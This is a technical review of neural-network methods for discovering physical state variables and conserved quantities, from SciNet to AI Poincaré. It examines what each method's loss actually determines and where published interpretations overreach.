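The designers wanted statistically independent latents because they reasoned that physically relevant parameters can vary independently. Let k and d be κ and b rescaled to run from −1 to 1. If an experimenter draws k and d independently, every combination occurs. The mixtures k + d and k − d are not independent, since k + d can equal 2 only when k and d are both 1, and then k − d must be 0. Requiring strict independence therefore favors k and d over their mixtures. But if the experimenter had drawn the mixtures independently, the same requirement would have excluded k and d.

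The first way of sampling makes physical sense because an experimenter can replace the spring without touching the damper. In a simulation, however, the programmer decides which numbers to vary separately.

SciNet's penalty is also weaker than a strict independence requirement. Rotating a pair of latents, like the axes of a graph, leaves the sum of their squared means unchanged. If both latents have the same noise, the whole penalty is unchanged, so the loss doesn't favor k and d over a rotated mixture. This is a simple case of a general theorem that independence alone cannot identify latent variables. The loss does favor separate latents when the two parameters need different accuracy. In the example above, κ moves the mass by 0.91 m across its range and b by only 0.22 m. Separate latents allow a small σ for κ and a larger one for b, whereas mixtures would need high accuracy in both. The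 pendulum's parameters probably separated in part because the questions were more sensitive to one than to the other.

### A collision and a count of quantum parameters

In the collision experiment, a 1 kg body circles a pivot at the end of a 1 m rod and collides with a free particle of the same mass. The encoder received five slightly noisy positions of each body before the collision. The question consisted of five positions of the free particle after the collision and a later time, and the decoder had to predict the rotating body's position at that time.

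Let ω be the rotating body's angular velocity, v the free particle's velocity at right angles to the rod at the moment of impact, and let primes mark the values after the collision. With these masses and this length, conservation of angular momentum gives

ω − v = ω′ − v′, and therefore ω′ = (ω − v) + v′.

The question already contains v′, so the decoder needs only the total angular momentum, ω − v, from before the collision. For instance, ω = 2 with v = −1 and ω = 1 with v = −2 both give 3, so they lead to the same answer to every question.

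The designers gave the network one latent, so to answer correctly it had to store the angular momentum or an invertible function of it. Its errors stayed below 4%, which would have been impossible with a single latent if the outcome had depended on ω and v separately. This combination of ω and v mattered because of the question asked. A question about the free particle's speed before the collision would have required different information. Because the masses and the rod never varied, the experiment could not distinguish angular momentum from a plain difference of velocities. Iten and colleagues suggest that conservation laws emerge naturally when a network compresses data to answer questions about several systems jointly. Their experiment supports this for cases where the network is told what happens to one body and must predict what happens to the other.

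Of the four experiments, the quantum one is the best evidence that SciNet can find the number of parameters needed, because the designers varied the number of latents. A qubit is a quantum system with two distinguishable states, and its state determines only the probabilities of measurement outcomes. Textbooks describe a pure state of n qubits, meaning a state with no missing information, with 2ⁿ complex numbers, or 2 × 2ⁿ real ones. Two fewer real numbers are enough, because the probabilities must sum to one and an overall phase has no observable effect. This leaves two parameters for one qubit and six for two qubits.

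SciNet received the probabilities of 10 fixed yes-or-no measurements on one qubit, or 30 on two qubits, and had to predict the outcome probability of another measurement. As the network was given more latents, the error stopped falling at two latents for one qubit and six for two qubits. When the fixed measurements could not determine the state, the error stayed high regardless of the number of latents.

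Iten and colleagues prove that a network with a smooth decoder needs at least n latents if the answers can reveal n independent degrees of freedom. Without smoothness, a single latent could store several numbers, for example by interleaving their digits. A real network may need more than n latents. For one qubit, a third latent reduced the error slightly further, because the states form the surface of a sphere and no continuous encoder can give every point on a sphere its own pair of coordinates.

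The experiment also used some quantum theory, because its designers described the measurement in each question using a known correspondence between measurements and states. They note that dial settings on a real apparatus could replace this description.

### Changing the questions

Several of SciNet's designers later concluded that statistical independence was the wrong criterion. In *Operationally meaningful representations of physical systems in neural networks*, Poulsen Nautrup, Metger and colleagues (2020) warned that such independence probably reflects unnoticed biases in how people collected the data. They proposed separating parameters by which questions they help answer. In fixed units, a particle's mass m and charge q contain the same information as m + q and m − q. Some experiments depend only on the mass, while hardly any depend only on m + q, so m and q are the more useful pair.

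Their network had one encoder and several decoders, each with its own set of questions, and a penalty on the number of latents that reached each decoder. In the simulation, two particles varied in mass and charge. Two decoders were trained to aim a projectile so that it knocked one of the particles into a hole under gravity. The other two were trained to do the same while the particle moved through the other particle's electric field. The three latents came to encode the first mass, the second mass and roughly the product of the charges. The charges affect the electric force between the particles only through that product.

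When Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues used two encoders and showed each the reference experiments of only one particle, neither encoder could compute the product of the two charges, so each stored its own particle's charge. The physics was the same, but dividing the observations differently led to different variables. A wider range of questions might favor the individual charges even with a single encoder. Ten particles have 45 pairwise products but only ten charges, so the charges would be the smaller set.

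The number of parameters needed depends on the sampled states as well as the questions. Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues also applied their method to two qubits but included mixed states, which allow for uncertainty about how the system was prepared. In theory, describing these states takes 15 parameters, compared with six for pure states alone. The network used 15 of its 20 latents, matching the theory.

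### What the update rule selects in the sky

The planetary experiment attracted the most attention. In *Physics Insights from Neural Networks*, a commentary that accompanied the published article, Krenn was impressed that SciNet switched to a heliocentric view "without explicitly being told to do so". But the rule that each latent must change by the same amount every week was a strong hint.

In the simulation, the angle of Earth as seen from the Sun grows by about 6.9° a week and that of Mars by about 3.7°. The angle of Mars as seen from Earth does not change at a constant rate, because Mars periodically reverses its apparent direction. The Sun's angle as seen from Earth does, because it always differs from Earth's angle as seen from the Sun by exactly half a turn. One of the network's two inputs was therefore already equivalent to a heliocentric angle, and the network had only one new angle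 to find.

A latent that counted the weeks would also satisfy the rule, so the rule alone does not single out these angles. The network must also recover both apparent angles from its two latents. Together, the two requirements favor angles that advance uniformly, but they do not determine which mixture of those angles the network learns. The sum of the two heliocentric angles grows by 10.6° a week and their difference by 3.2°, and this pair works as well as the original. SciNet learned mixtures, although according to the article's summary of the experiment, the latents hold the two angles themselves.

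Uniformly advancing angles don't put the Sun at the center either. The arrow from Earth to Mars is the sum of an arrow from Earth to the Sun and one from the Sun to Mars. Adding them in the other order gives an Earth-centered construction. The first arrow then starts at Earth and runs 1.52 units in the direction of Mars as seen from the Sun, and the second runs one unit in the direction of the Sun as seen from Earth. This is a simplified version of Ptolemy's model, in which Mars moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose center circles Earth. Unruh (2008) points out in *Dispelling myths and highlighting history of the heliocentric model* that an outer planet's angle on its epicycle always equals the Sun's angle in that system, so the same two latents fit both the Sun-centered and the Earth-centered model.

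Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis made a related objection in *Are Neural Networks About to Reinvent Physics?* (Nautilus, 2019). They argued that the network extracts two numbers, which people then identify as angles around the Sun. They also pointed out that both simulated orbits lie in the same plane, whereas the real orbit of Mars is tilted by 1.8°, which spreads its path in the sky over a band about 4° wide.

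The simulation's circular orbits matter even more than the missing tilt. Mars's real orbit is elongated, so its angle as seen from the Sun runs up to about 11° ahead of or behind a uniformly advancing angle. Unruh explains that Ptolemy measured uniform motion from the equant, a point on the far side of the orbit's center, and that this agrees with Kepler's second law to a first approximation. If Iten and colleagues had trained SciNet on real orbits with the same rule, angles seen from near the equant would have fit the rule better than angles seen from the Sun. They acknowledge that many systems have no representation with so simple a rule, and suggest trying progressively more complex rules.

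### Learning the rule as well

Li, Gu and Wu (2024), in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, removed the restriction to constant steps. In their extension of SciNet, a second network f learns the rate at which the latents h change, so that dh/dt = f(h). They repeated the planetary experiment with one to four latents and chose two, because one gave a much larger error and a third or fourth reduced the error only slightly.

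Under this looser rule, the network could have used its inputs, the two apparent angles, as its latents. Earth lies inside the orbit of Mars, so a line of sight from Earth crosses that orbit only once. The two apparent angles therefore determine both heliocentric angles and obey their own, complicated differential equation. The latents nevertheless became mixtures of the heliocentric angles, and f became nearly constant. The learned rates differed from the expected constants by about 10%. This is better evidence than the original experiment that angles changing at a constant rate are easy to learn from such data, because the setup did not require constant rates. However, the simulated orbits were still circular, and f was a small network, which can easily represent a constant.

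The mixtures are less surprising given how Li and colleagues changed the loss. They found that random noise in the latents made training unstable, so they set it to zero but kept the penalty. Without noise, σ has no effect on the answers, and training can set it to whatever value minimizes the penalty. The penalty then only keeps the means small, which doesn't distinguish a pair of latents from its rotated versions.

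Li and colleagues also applied the method to gravity and quantum mechanics. For a light body moving around a heavy one, two latents held mixtures of the distance between the bodies and its rate of change. The test was not very demanding. The simulated orbits differed only in their starting distance, so at any moment the data formed a curve, and mixtures are easier to fit to a curve than to points spread over a plane.

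For a quantum particle, the network received only the probability density at 50 positions. It learned mixtures of the wave function ψ and its slope, although the density ρ = ψ² and its slope contain the same information apart from the sign of ψ. The reason may be that ψ, the textbook variable, also obeys the simpler law in this case. In a potential V, the wave function obeys ψ″ = Vψ, while the density obeys ρ″ = ρ′²/(2ρ) + 2Vρ, which is undefined wherever the density is zero. A network might therefore learn the textbook variable without any hint from a physicist.

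The most ambitious example concerned spin, the intrinsic angular momentum of particles such as electrons. Physicists took spin seriously after an uneven magnetic field split a beam of silver atoms in two. Li and colleagues simulated a uniform field, which leaves a single stripe on the screen, and the network needed four latents, compared with two for a particle without spin. They concluded that a machine can find the hidden structure without the split beam. The count suggests that one wave function is not enough. But the simulated data came from the two-component equation for spin, and people had to know that equation to recognize the latents as mixtures of its components and their slopes.

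To separate the mixtures, Li and colleagues added the assumption that one latent is the rate of change of another, as in a second-order equation. This recovered distance and velocity for gravity, and the wave function and its slope for the quantum particle. It failed for spin because the assumption still holds when h₁ and h₃ are mixtures of the two wave functions and h₂ and h₄ are the same mixtures of their slopes. Separating the components would require a further assumption, or questions that concern only one of them.

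Physicists have also used independent latents where no textbook gives the number of parameters. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes several such analyses in cosmology, including some that count the degrees of freedom in the density profiles of dark matter halos, the clumps of invisible matter around galaxies. To interpret the latents, researchers measure how much information each one shares with known physical quantities.

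## Counting and learning state variables from video

SciNet learned its own latent variables, but people still chose its inputs, which were positions, angles and probabilities. A video frame of 128 × 128 color pixels is a list of 49,152 brightness values, none of which is an angle or a velocity. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to work out from such frames how many state variables a system has and what they might be. The journal version appeared in 2022 as *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*.

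### Predicting frames, then compressing

The method trains two networks in sequence. The first takes two consecutive frames, because a single frame doesn't show velocity, and predicts the frames that follow. All the information passes through a layer much smaller than the images but still much larger than necessary, for example 64 numbers wide. A geometric formula then estimates the intrinsic dimension of this layer's vectors, meaning the smallest number of coordinates needed to locate them within the data set. If the estimate is four, the second network is an autoencoder with four latent variables, from which it learns to rebuild the first network's vectors. Chen and colleagues call these four variables *neural state variables*.

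Chen and colleagues found that a simpler method, narrowing the first network's layer until its predictions fail, doesn't work reliably for video, because the pictures deteriorate before the layer reaches the right width. Iten and colleagues counted the parameters of quantum states in much the same way, but their network, SciNet, had at most 30 probabilities to compress in that experiment, while a pair of video frames has almost 100,000 numbers.

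### Dimension from the distances between neighbors

The formula comes from a 2004 paper by Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel and uses only the distances between points. On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbors inside it. On a plane the number grows fourfold, and in m dimensions it grows by a factor of 2ᵐ. Let Tⱼ be the distance from a point to its jth nearest neighbor, with k neighbors in all. If the points are spread evenly nearby, a randomly chosen neighbor within the distance Tₖ lies within a smaller distance r with probability (r/Tₖ)ᵐ. The logarithm of Tₖ/Tⱼ is then 1/m on average, so the estimate is the reciprocal of the measured average:

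m = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ log(Tₖ/Tⱼ) ]⁻¹,

where the sum runs from j = 1 to k − 1. The program repeats this for every point and averages the results.

For example, suppose a point's four nearest neighbors lie at distances 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2, so that the number of neighbors grows with the square of the distance, as on a plane. The logarithms of 2/1, 2/1.41 and 2/1.73 are 0.69, 0.35 and 0.14. Their average is 0.39, which gives an estimate of 2.5. With twenty neighbors spaced by the same rule, the estimate falls to 2.16. The formula rarely returns a whole number, so a researcher has to round the result.

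Camera noise pushes the estimate up because it makes every pair of frames differ by a similar extra amount, which moves the ratios Tₖ/Tⱼ towards 1. Scarce data tends to push the estimate down. In six dimensions, halving the typical distance between neighbors takes 64 times as many frames, so with few frames the neighborhoods are large and often extend past the edge of the data, where there are no more neighbors to count.

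The first network makes the estimate much more accurate. When the team applied the formula directly to images of a single pendulum, it gave 3.65 instead of the correct 2. When they applied it to the trained network's latent vectors, it gave 2.05. The estimate from the images is probably too high because two pictures of a thin rod differ by about the same amount whether the rods are 40° or 90° apart, as long as they don't overlap. Pixel distances between images therefore level off as the angle grows, which has the same effect as noise.

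### Nine systems and the rounding rule

Chen and colleagues filmed five systems: a double pendulum with rigid arms, a "swing stick" (a kinetic ornament with two linked arms), an inflatable air dancer, a lava lamp and a fire. They simulated the other four, which were a body in circular motion, a pattern of chemical waves, a single pendulum and a double pendulum with an elastic arm. The elastic double pendulum needs six state variables: two angles, two angular velocities, the length of the elastic arm and the rate at which that length changes.

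The original study's counts were easy to interpret only for the three systems with two variables. The estimates were 4.71 for the rigid double pendulum, 4.89 for the swing stick and 5.34 for the elastic pendulum. Ordinary rounding turns all three into 5, but the correct counts are 4, 4 and 6. Chen and colleagues got these by rounding to the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs. They took this rule from mechanics and applied it after the networks had finished. It has no obvious justification for flames or a lava lamp, and it would rule out the correct answer for any system with an odd number of variables. For example, a later study that Huang and Chen worked on found that three variables describe a fluid flowing past a cylinder, in agreement with earlier mathematical analysis.

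In *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) reran the older method on the same nine systems and compared it with TIDE, a new method that discourages latent variables from changing abruptly. Hod Lipson had also worked on the original study and the 2009 symbolic regression experiments. The team trained each method on three random divisions of the data and averaged the estimates.

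| System | Correct number | Chen and colleagues | Older method, rerun by Zhang and colleagues | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular motion | 2 | 2.19 | 2.10 | 2.13 |
| Chemical waves | 2 | 2.16 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.05 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Rigid double pendulum | 4 | 4.71 | 3.52 | 4.02 |
| Swing stick | 4 | 4.89 | 3.86 | 4.26 |
| Elastic double pendulum | 6 | 5.34 | 4.46 | 6.00 |
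| Air dancer | unknown | 7.57 | 4.29 | 3.60 |
| Lava lamp | unknown | 7.89 | 5.05 | 4.99 |
| Fire | unknown | 24 after rounding | 10.39 | 8.01 |

For the three systems with two variables, all nine estimates lie within 0.2 of the correct number. For the fire, two applications of nominally the same method gave estimates that differ by more than a factor of two. Zhang and colleagues used 64 numbers in the intermediate layer throughout, and differences in training may explain the rest of the gap. Whatever the cause, the fire's count depends heavily on details of the procedure, so 24 can't yet be treated as a property of the fire itself.

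Zhang and colleagues attribute TIDE's impressive estimates of 4.02 and 6.00 to the smoother latent variables. But TIDE also uses a different estimator, DANCo, which uses the angles between neighbors as well as their distances, so the comparison can't show which change improved the counts. The small spread of TIDE's estimates doesn't measure their accuracy. The three estimates for the fire varied by only about 0.01, but nobody knows the correct number.

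Even a reliable count would be weak evidence that learners agree on variables. A smooth reparametrization doesn't change the dimension of a data set, so two learners that both keep the pendulum's full state in smooth coordinates must both get a count of two, even if their variables are very different. In Wentworth's terms, such a count supports abstractability but hardly tests convergence.

### Different variables after every restart

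Chen and colleagues found that two of the four neural state variables for the double pendulum loosely matched the angles of the arms. The other two did not match any quantity they tried, including angular and linear velocities, kinetic and potential energies, and combinations of these. The variables still supported good predictions. In *Learning state variables for physical systems*, a commentary on the article, Boris Kramer (2022) pointed out that the variables also have no units and that an expert must still assign them a meaning.

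The researchers then restarted the program to see whether it would find the same variables. It returned the same number each time, but the variables were different, according to Columbia Engineering (2022), which announced the work under the headline *Columbia Engineering Roboticists Discover Alternative Physics*. Lipson had wondered whether an intelligent alien race would discover the same physical laws as humans, and Columbia Engineering concluded that there are alternative ways to describe the universe.

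The restarted networks had the same architecture, training goal and videos, and differed only in their random starting values. The second network's reconstruction error, as with any autoencoder, is the same for every reparametrization of its latent variables, so it gave no reason to prefer one set of variables over another. The restarts are therefore good evidence that prediction and compression alone don't lead to angles and velocities. They are weak evidence of alternative physics, because all the sets may encode the same states and obey the same law in different coordinates.

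Kinetic and potential energy are not a valid alternative set of state variables for a single pendulum, although Zhang and colleagues write that they can describe it as well as its angle and angular velocity can. A pendulum 30° to the left has the same two energies as one 30° to the right moving at the same speed, whether either is rising or falling. The two energies therefore don't determine whether the kinetic energy is about to grow or shrink.

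### Adding smoothness

If the loss leaves the choice of variables open, researchers can narrow it with a further assumption. Plots of the original neural state variables jump about even when the pendulum moves smoothly. Huang, Cho and Chen (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, added a penalty for large jumps between consecutive states. A network could satisfy this by squeezing all its states into a tiny region, so they added a second constraint that spreads the states out. Another network then learns a function F that gives the rate of change of the variables V at every point:

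dV/dt = F(V).

Researchers can do calculus with the smooth variables, although these are still not angles and velocities. Huang and colleagues found equilibria by looking for points where F is zero, tested whether nearby states stay close, and estimated the natural frequencies of small oscillations. They also distinguished chaotic from regular motion in a filmed double pendulum. They caution that people must still verify such findings, which depend on how well the videos cover the system's possible states.

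Natural frequency is a useful case because it doesn't depend on which smooth variables the network has learned. For small swings of the one-metre pendulum, the equations are dθ/dt = ω and dω/dt = −9.8θ. Written in the mixtures u = θ + ω and v = θ − ω, they become

du/dt = −4.4u − 5.4v,  dv/dt = 5.4u + 4.4v.

These look nothing like the original pair, but the frequency is the same. For a two-variable system like this, whose diagonal coefficients sum to zero, the frequency is the square root of the determinant. The determinant in the new variables is −4.4 × 4.4 + 5.4 × 5.4 = 9.8, the same as in the old ones, so the frequency is 3.13 radians per second in both. A smooth but nonlinear change of variables also preserves the frequency. Two learners can therefore recover entirely different variables but the same frequency, which makes the frequency a better candidate for observer-independence than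 any of the variables.

TIDE gets closer to familiar variables. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that the variables people choose usually describe a system accurately, obey simple equations and change smoothly. So they trained an autoencoder together with a small network that predicts the next state, and penalized differences between consecutive latent values, differences between those differences, and so on up to the fourth order.

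On a single pendulum, the resulting variables scored 1.13 on this penalty, against 178 for the older method. This is expected, since TIDE trains on the penalty and the older method doesn't. A more informative test used the symbolic regression library PySR to write each latent variable as a formula in the angle and angular velocity. The average squared error was 0.006 for TIDE and 0.34 for the older method. For the double pendulum, the errors were 0.007 and 0.26. A third measure was the information that the latent variables share with the textbook ones. TIDE scored clearly higher on the single pendulum but only slightly higher on the double pendulum, at 1.39 against 1.35. For the double pendulum, TIDE mainly made the information easier to read.

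More readable does not mean familiar. One of the pendulum's variables was

(0.27 − 0.15 sin(θ + 1.48)) sin(2θ − 0.9) − 0.74 sin θ − 0.26,

and the appendix to the same paper lists a different formula for the first variable. For a pendulum hanging at rest, the first formula gives −0.35 and the second 0.65. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their variables don't correspond directly to the standard ones. They describe the method as needing no prior knowledge of the system, which is fair in the sense that nobody told it about angles. But they picked smoothness because human variables have it, and they set the strength of the penalty to values that yielded meaningful variables. When the correct number of variables was known, they also gave it to the final network instead of using the estimate.

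### Keeping only what predicts the future

Both of these methods rebuild images or predict them, so their latent variables must hold whatever affects the pixels. Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics*, removed this requirement. Their method, DySIB, never produces an image. It takes a short window of frames X and a slightly later window Y, encodes them as latent variables Z and Z′, and minimizes

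I(X; Z) + I(Y; Z′) − β I(Z; Z′).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first two terms penalize the encoder for keeping details of the frames, and the last rewards it when the earlier latents predict the later ones. With β set to 100, the prediction term dominates. To estimate that term, the program compares the true later state with later states from other examples in the same batch. The estimate rises when the prediction fits the true state better than it fits the others.

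Martini and colleagues state that they built in two assumptions from physics. The same encoder processes both windows, so a state has the same coordinates whenever it occurs. The predictor computes only a small change and adds it to the current state, as when integrating a differential equation over a short time step.

Martini and colleagues applied DySIB to the single-pendulum videos of Chen and colleagues, reduced to 28 × 28 gray pixels. There were 1,200 one-second videos, including small swings and full rotations. Martini and colleagues describe the videos as recordings of a physical pendulum, but the appendix to the original study lists the single pendulum among the simulated systems. DySIB's success therefore doesn't show that it works on footage from a real camera.

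The estimated information rose until the network had two latent variables and then leveled off. It also leveled off at two frames per window, as expected, because one frame shows the angle θ but finding the velocity ω requires a second. Small networks trained afterwards could read both θ and ω from two latents but could read neither from one. Learning the angle took about four to eight training videos, while learning the velocity took about 256. When Martini and colleagues provided more latents than necessary, the states still formed a surface of dimension close to two.

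Martini and colleagues trained at least ten networks for each setting and reported the one with the most predictive information on test videos. This selection is fairly harmless because the criterion doesn't involve θ or ω, and their plots include the other runs.

DySIB could store static features of a scene even though it doesn't reconstruct images. If each video had its own constant background color, the color would be a strong clue to which later window belongs to which earlier one, so the loss would reward the network for storing it. The loss would still favor discarding random flicker, which doesn't help match windows. The count of two state variables therefore depends on using videos in which only the pendulum's state varied.

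### The ring-shaped plane

DySIB's two latents form a ring when plotted on a plane. The pendulum's angle varies around the ring, and its angular velocity varies with distance from the center. Small swings trace closed curves around the point where the pendulum hangs at rest, and full rotations circle the ring's hole. Martini and colleagues call this match with the textbook picture unexpected and their central result, since the loss doesn't specify a shape.

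Much of the match follows from continuity. A pendulum at 179° is almost in the same position as one at −179°, so the angle wraps around, and the possible pairs of θ and ω form the surface of a cylinder. A continuous map that sends different states to different points can only flatten a cylinder onto a plane as a ring. The states at each value of ω form a loop around the hole, and the loops are nested in order of velocity. They can be stretched or bent, and either direction of rotation can lie on the inside, but the general layout is fixed. TIDE's variables for the same pendulum also have this layout, with the angle changing around the ring and the velocity changing from the inner edge to the outer one. The two methods do agree, but both discourage abrupt changes. The older method doesn't, and it produced a fragmented plane from the same videos.

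The coordinates within the ring are not uniquely determined. Any smooth invertible change of the latents preserves their true mutual information, and the penalty on the encoder mainly fixes their center and overall scale. The restriction to small, simple steps may favor some coordinates in practice, but Martini and colleagues warn that another run could still produce very different-looking coordinates for the same dynamics. They suggest converting every result to a standard form, for example by using the natural modes of the learned motion as coordinates, but do not establish whether this would be enough in general.

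The DySIB paper also does not claim that the method learned the pendulum's period or conserved quantities accurately. It checks the learned variables by showing that simple networks can compute θ and ω from them, which requires knowing θ and ω in advance. For a lava lamp, whose state variables are unknown, researchers would have to rely on indirect tests, such as whether the learned variables can be used to predict motions unlike those in the training videos.

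## Finding conserved quantities from trajectories

A conserved quantity must stay constant while the state changes, a stricter condition than a state variable has to meet. Several programs use this condition as their training goal. It rules out most functions of the state, but many still satisfy it.

### What constancy leaves open

If energy E is conserved, so is any function of E. If several quantities are conserved, so is any function that combines them. For example, a planet orbiting the Sun conserves its energy E and angular momentum L, so it also conserves E + 3L and EL. The fact that E and L are constant is therefore no reason to report them instead of these combinations.

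The motion determines the *level sets* and the number of *functionally independent* conserved quantities. A level set is a set of states that share the same values of all the conserved quantities. *AI Poincaré 2.0* (Liu, Madhavan and Tegmark, 2022) defines quantities as independent if none of them is a function of the others, so E, L and E + 3L count as two independent quantities.

Consider a ball that oscillates in two directions, x and y, with equal frequencies. Its state consists of four numbers, x, y and the momenta pₓ and p_y. In suitable units, it conserves

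x² + pₓ²,  y² + p_y²,  L = y pₓ − x p_y,  K = xy + pₓp_y.

However, L² + K² equals the product of the first two expressions, so only three of the four are independent. Apart from its sign, L is the angular momentum, while K is much less common in physics. Liu and colleagues' program, which searched for formulas in order of length, returned K and discarded L as redundant. The two formulas are equally long, but the program happened to try plus signs before minus signs, and it would have returned L if the order had been reversed.

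### Counting with AI Poincaré

It is possible to count conserved quantities without finding any of them. Liu and Tegmark (2020), in *AI Poincaré*, start from the fact that each independent conserved quantity removes one dimension from the region a trajectory can reach. If the state consists of N numbers and the trajectory fills all of the region it is allowed to reach, then

number of conserved quantities = N − dimension of the region.

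For the ball, N is 4. With equal frequencies, it returns to its starting state after one period, so its trajectory is a closed loop. A loop has one dimension, so there are 4 − 1 = 3 conserved quantities. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, such as √2, the motion never repeats. Over time, the two oscillations come arbitrarily close to every combination of phases, and the trajectory fills a two-dimensional surface shaped like a doughnut, or torus. This gives 4 − 2 = 2 conserved quantities, which are the energies of the x and y oscillations.

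AI Poincaré measures the dimension in several steps. It first rescales the data so that they are equally spread out in every direction. If the data hardly vary in some direction, a weighted sum of the state variables is conserved, and the program counts this and removes the direction. It then adds random noise to each remaining state x to get a displaced point y, and trains a network P to undo the displacement by minimizing the average of

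‖P(y) − x‖².

The network can't estimate how far the noise moved a point along the surface, so its best correction is to pull the point straight back to the surface. After training, the program starts from one state and repeatedly adds noise and pulls the result back. The points it collects spread along the surface but not away from it. The program then calculates each direction's share of the total variance and counts one conserved quantity for each share below 0.1/N.

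The result depends on the size of the noise. A single oscillator traces a circle in the plane of position and momentum. If the noise is as large as the circle, the points land all around it and spread equally in both directions, so the program finds no conserved quantity. If the noise is smaller than the errors in the data, the points again scatter in every direction. A piece of the circle looks like a line only when the noise is between these sizes. Noise of about a tenth of the data's spread worked for all five systems that Liu and Tegmark simulated.

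| System | Numbers in the state | Conserved quantities counted | Formulas recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic oscillator | 2 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Planet orbiting a star | 4 | 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 | for small swings only |
| Charged particle in a magnetic mirror | 4 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Three bodies under gravity | 12 | 6 | 5 of 6 |

All the counts agree with theory. To test their stability, Liu and Tegmark repeated the measurement from 100 different points on each trajectory, and the rounded count was correct every time. They obtained the formulas with AI Feynman, which requires a target value for each data point, so they required the formula to equal 1 on one trajectory and 2 on another.

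The number of conserved quantities can depend on scale even with perfect data, as it does for a ball that oscillates at frequencies in the ratio 17:23. The ball's trajectory eventually closes into a loop, so the exact count is three. But the loop winds around the torus so many times that, for oscillations of amplitude 1, neighboring strands are only about 0.22 apart. Noise much larger than this makes the loop indistinguishable from the surface of the torus, and the count drops to two.

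The count also describes the trajectory, not necessarily the system. A double pendulum generally conserves only its energy. When Liu and Tegmark released both arms from about 65°, the motion was periodic and the count rose to three. For small swings it was two, because the motion splits into two patterns that each conserve their own energy. When they changed the law of gravity slightly, so that the long axis of a planet's orbit turned slowly, the direction of the axis counted as conserved over short times but not long ones. Physicists would recognize all of these as real features of the motion, but the program doesn't identify which ones matter. Liu and Tegmark point out that a pixel that stays black throughout a video is also a conserved quantity by their definition.

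### Smoothness and other requirements

The later program, AI Poincaré 2.0, starts from the equations of motion instead of trajectories. It trains networks H whose gradient ∇H, the direction in which H increases fastest, should be at right angles to the motion f. The loss is the average of

(f · ∇H)² / (|f|² |∇H|²).

Dividing by |∇H|² prevents a network from lowering the loss by making H almost constant. A further penalty discourages parallel gradients across networks, and the program then counts the independent gradients.

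The most interesting result was one that the researchers had not expected. For a ball with frequencies in the ratio 1:2, the program counted three conserved quantities. Liu had expected two, because angular momentum isn't conserved in this case. The program was right. For unit mass, the third quantity can be written as

y(x² − vₓ²) + x vₓ v_y,

where vₓ and v_y are the velocities. This is better evidence than another rediscovery of energy, since the researchers could hardly have steered the program towards a quantity they didn't know about.

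Even the number of conserved quantities depends on whether they must be continuous. A theorem guarantees that a system with s state variables has s − 1 independent conserved quantities in a small region around any state that is not at rest. The ball therefore has three locally, even if its frequency ratio is irrational. In that case, the trajectory comes arbitrarily close to every point of the torus, so a continuous function that is constant along the trajectory must be constant on the entire torus. This means the third quantity has no continuous version for the whole torus, and the count of two is correct only if conserved quantities have to be continuous.

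Neural networks favor smooth functions, so this requirement is more or less built in. Liu and colleagues regard that as an advantage, because physicists have no use for a quantity that jumps everywhere. The slightest measurement error would also make the value of such a quantity unknowable, so any learner with imperfect sensors has reason to ignore it.

But the preference for smoothness can also exclude exact conserved quantities. With friction, an oscillator's state spirals inward. If its angle θ grows by one radian per second and its distance r from the center shrinks as e^(−γt), then θ + (ln r)/γ is constant. When friction is weak, this function varies extremely rapidly with r. With γ = 0.01, the network instead learned a function of r alone. The energy is proportional to r² and is only approximately conserved here.

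Liu and colleagues needed a stronger assumption for three bodies moving in a plane under gravity. This system has 12 state variables, and without further restrictions the program counted 11 conserved quantities, as the theorem implies. They then required each quantity to have the form

H = Σ g(position and velocity of one body) + Σ h(distance between two bodies).

The original program counted six conserved quantities because it included the position of the center of mass, which stays fixed only if the total momentum is zero. When restricted to sums over the parts of a system that respect the symmetries of space and time, the program counted four: the energy, the angular momentum and the two components of momentum. The restriction follows Lev Landau's textbook, which says physicists reserve the name "conservation law" for quantities of this form. It excludes the angular momentum of the center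 of mass, which is smooth and conserved but contains products of one body's position with another's velocity. The textbook list of four therefore depends on a human preference for sums as well as on the motion.

### Networks that output the quantity itself

Other networks take a state and return a single number, which should be the value of a conserved quantity. Their designers have to prevent them from returning the same number for every state, and have done so in different ways.

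Wetzel, Melko and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symmetry Invariants and Conserved Quantities by Interpreting Siamese Neural Networks*, turned the problem into a comparison. A siamese network applies the same function f to two states, x and x′, and calculates

F = sigmoid( w (f(x) − f(x′))² + b ),

where the sigmoid function converts any number into a probability, and w and b are learned. F is the probability that the two states belong to different trajectories. The loss is the cross-entropy, −ln F for pairs from different trajectories and −ln(1 − F) for pairs from the same one. A constant f would make all pairs look alike, so the network has to find something that stays the same within trajectories and differs between them.

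For a planet orbiting a star, the network classified 97% of new pairs correctly. A polynomial fit gave f ≈ −403 (x v_y − y vₓ), a multiple of the angular momentum, and f was not correlated with the energy. When Wetzel and colleagues simulated planets that all had the same angular momentum, the accuracy was 99% and f was correlated with the energy. The fit could not produce a formula for f until the researchers added 1/r, the inverse of the distance to the star, to its inputs. The network had learned the quantity without being given 1/r, but the researchers needed to know what they were looking for to write the formula down.

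ConservNet, which Ha and Jeong (2021), in *Discovering conservation laws from trajectories via machine learning*, introduced, works on each trajectory separately. Its loss for one trajectory is

Var F(x) + |Q − Var F(x + ε)|,

where F is the network's output, Var is the variance over the trajectory, ε is random noise and Q is a fixed number, set to 1. The first term requires the output to be constant along the trajectory. The second requires it to vary when noise pushes the states off the trajectory. A constant function has zero variance in both cases and therefore a loss of Q.

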